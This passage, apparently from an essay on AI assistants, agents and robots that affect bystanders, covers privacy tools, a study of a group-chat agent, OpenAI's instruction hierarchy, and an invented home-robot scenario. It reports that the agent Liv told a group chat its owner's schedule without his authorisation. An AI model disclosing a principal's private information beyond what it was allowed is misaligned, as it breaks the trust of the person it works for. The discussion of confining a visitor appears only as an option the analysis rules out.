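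Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the risks (27%). They had only proposed responses to another 70, and the review records none for 16. The tools meant to give affected people some awareness or control show the same pattern.

| Tool | What it protects against | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping camera images before uploading them to a cloud-based model | Exposing nearby people and their surroundings | Tested |
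| Recording only the owner's voice, or filtering out other speakers | Storing overheard conversations | Tested |
| Visible recording signals, consent requests and opt-outs for bystanders | Recording people who don't know or don't want it | Proposed |
| Rules and activity records for shared accounts | Co-users reading or reusing private chats | Proposed |
| Ways to hide, mute or move an assistant's virtual figure | Distraction and discomfort | Proposed |

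Neither of the tested tools prompts the bystander for any input. With the cropped images, the user confirms the upload. The audio filters protect bystanders by leaving their voices out of the recording, which may be better than asking for consent, since a person who isn't recorded has nothing to refuse. The filters also need to recognise only the owner's voice, whereas an assistant that lets a visitor opt out must be able to recognise that visitor's voice in order to exclude it.

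The same filter could be dangerous on a robot, because a machine that discards every voice except its owner's won't respond when a visitor says "stop". A designer could have the robot detect a few such words from anyone, using only on-device processing and storing nothing. Even then, no tool in the table would help a visitor if the robot were blocking their way.

### Agreeing to an agent's presence

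People may also agree to share a space with an AI system without knowing what it does. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026), Leonardo Borges describes building a personal agent called Liv. He gave it a picture and its own phone number, and added it to nine group chats with about 15 to 20 people. In one of them, a friend shared a photograph of her baby and was hurt when Liv did not react to it. She had agreed to have Liv in the group, but nobody had explained to her that Liv processed every message and image, and could store what it learned in files that only Borges controlled.

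Borges and Gill conclude that consent to an agent's presence is different from consent to its processing of what people share. The law already limits consent to what a person agreed to, but people can now more easily misjudge what they are agreeing to. Borges and Gill think group members pictured an ordinary chatbot, whose memory belongs to the person talking to it. By contrast, they report that when OpenAI brought ChatGPT into group chats, it kept personal memory out and did not create new memories from the chats.

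Information leaked in the other direction too. When a friend suggested lunch on a Friday, Liv told the group, without Borges's authorisation, that his only commitment that day was a family call at 11 p.m.

The evidence comes from one agent, two months of use and twelve interviews with Borges's friends. It leaves out people who left the groups or refused to have Liv in them. Borges also sells a version of the agent. These are good reasons to doubt how common the misunderstanding is, but the distinction doesn't depend on the size of the sample. It also applied to the researchers' own study. Their first consent form covered the interviews but not the use of people's chat messages, so they went back and asked all 13 people whose messages they had used. All of them agreed, so asking separately about processing is at least feasible in a small group.

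Getting consent would be much harder for an agent that meets new people every day. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts asked whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders, and left the question open. Jenkins and colleagues warn that asking at every step would train people to click without reading, as cookie banners have. Withdrawing consent may not work either, because another agent may already have received the data. Storing nothing about bystanders by default avoids both problems, but Liv then could not have remembered a friend's birthday.

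### What developers' rules say about other people

Companies that build AI models publish rules for how the models should treat instructions, and a robot built on such a model inherits them. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists preventing serious harm to "users or others" as one of three goals. It ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and no developer or user can override them. They are mostly prohibitions, including one on causing direct physical harm to people. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from the developer (the company building the product), instructions from the user, and guidelines that context alone can override.

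A user therefore can't order a robot to knock someone over. It is less clear what happens when an order makes a fall slightly more likely. OpenAI wants models to limit the side effects of what they do, but the ranking includes no threshold of risk to other people above which a user's order stops counting. A robot maker has reason to set its own limit, such as slowing down near people, as a developer instruction, which would outrank the user. If the limit were only a guideline, a user could override it by saying "hurry up".

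Bystanders have no place in the ranking. Quoted text, tool results, and images or sound supplied as data carry no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. This keeps a stranger from talking a robot into opening the front door, but it also means the robot might give no weight to a visitor's "please wait." Or it might mistake the visitor for its user, an error that Chen and colleagues found in studies of spoken assistants. The maker has to let anyone tell the robot to stop or keep back, but let only users tell it to do anything else. A stranger could abuse this permission to delay an errand, but not to get into the house.

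OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. It updated the rules in August 2026. The changes named in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises, and being clear about what a model can do, but not bystanders.

### A robot told to hurry past an unsteady visitor

Leila's taxi is waiting, and she tells her home robot to fetch her bag from the bedroom and hurry. Her neighbour Tomas, who is 84 and unsteady, is about to step from the living room into the corridor. All the figures in this case are invented. A fall has a severity of 30 on the same 0-to-100 scale as before. Tomas's influence is measured over the next ten seconds, in which he could stay where he is or go to the bathroom, the kitchen or the front door.

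| What the robot does | Falls per million errands | Tomas's risk | Tomas's influence | Delay for Leila |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts the living-room door on its way | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | None |
| Hurries past him | 100 | 3,000 | 2 bits | None |
| Passes him slowly | 20 | 600 | 1.5 bits | 5 seconds |
| Waits in the bedroom until he has gone by | 2 | 60 | 2 bits | 20 seconds |

If the robot's maker leaves out the table's influence column and counts only injuries and delay, the best option is to shut Tomas in, which is the domestic version of freezing the bystander. If the maker counts only influence, hurrying past looks as good as waiting. The maker needs to count injuries, delay and influence, and to add a rule that the robot may not confine people to save time.

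Without that option, the working rule for car passengers applies in the ordinary case, so Leila may not raise Tomas's risk from 60 to 3,000 to save herself 20 seconds. The robot should wait and tell her it is waiting, so that she can fetch the bag herself if she prefers.

Now suppose Leila is having an asthma attack and the robot is bringing her inhaler. Each second of delay adds 50 to her risk. Adding the two people's risks gives 3,000 for hurrying, 850 for passing slowly and 1,060 for waiting. Passing slowly has the lowest total, but it gives Tomas ten times the risk he would face if the robot waited. (Shutting the door would score better still, so the rule against confinement has a real cost here.)

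Unlike a cyclist beside a moving car, Tomas is close enough to ask. The robot can say that Leila needs her inhaler and ask whether it may come past. If asking takes two seconds, the total for slow passing rises to 950, which is still less than the total for waiting. Tomas will almost certainly say yes. If he doesn't hear, the robot can reasonably presume that he would agree, because the risk to him is small and Leila's need is serious. If he says no, the robot should wait. Waiting instead of passing then leaves Leila worse off by 750 and Tomas better off by 540, and that difference is too small to justify overriding his refusal.

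The robot also has to detect that Tomas is unsteady. It could do this by analyzing how he walks, but that would reveal information about his health, and his agreement to visit Leila doesn't cover having a machine assess his balance. The maker could delete the assessment as soon as he has gone by. A simpler solution, which requires no assessment, is for the robot to treat everyone as unsteady and wait every time. If it meets people in the corridor 30 times a day, the waits add up to ten minutes.
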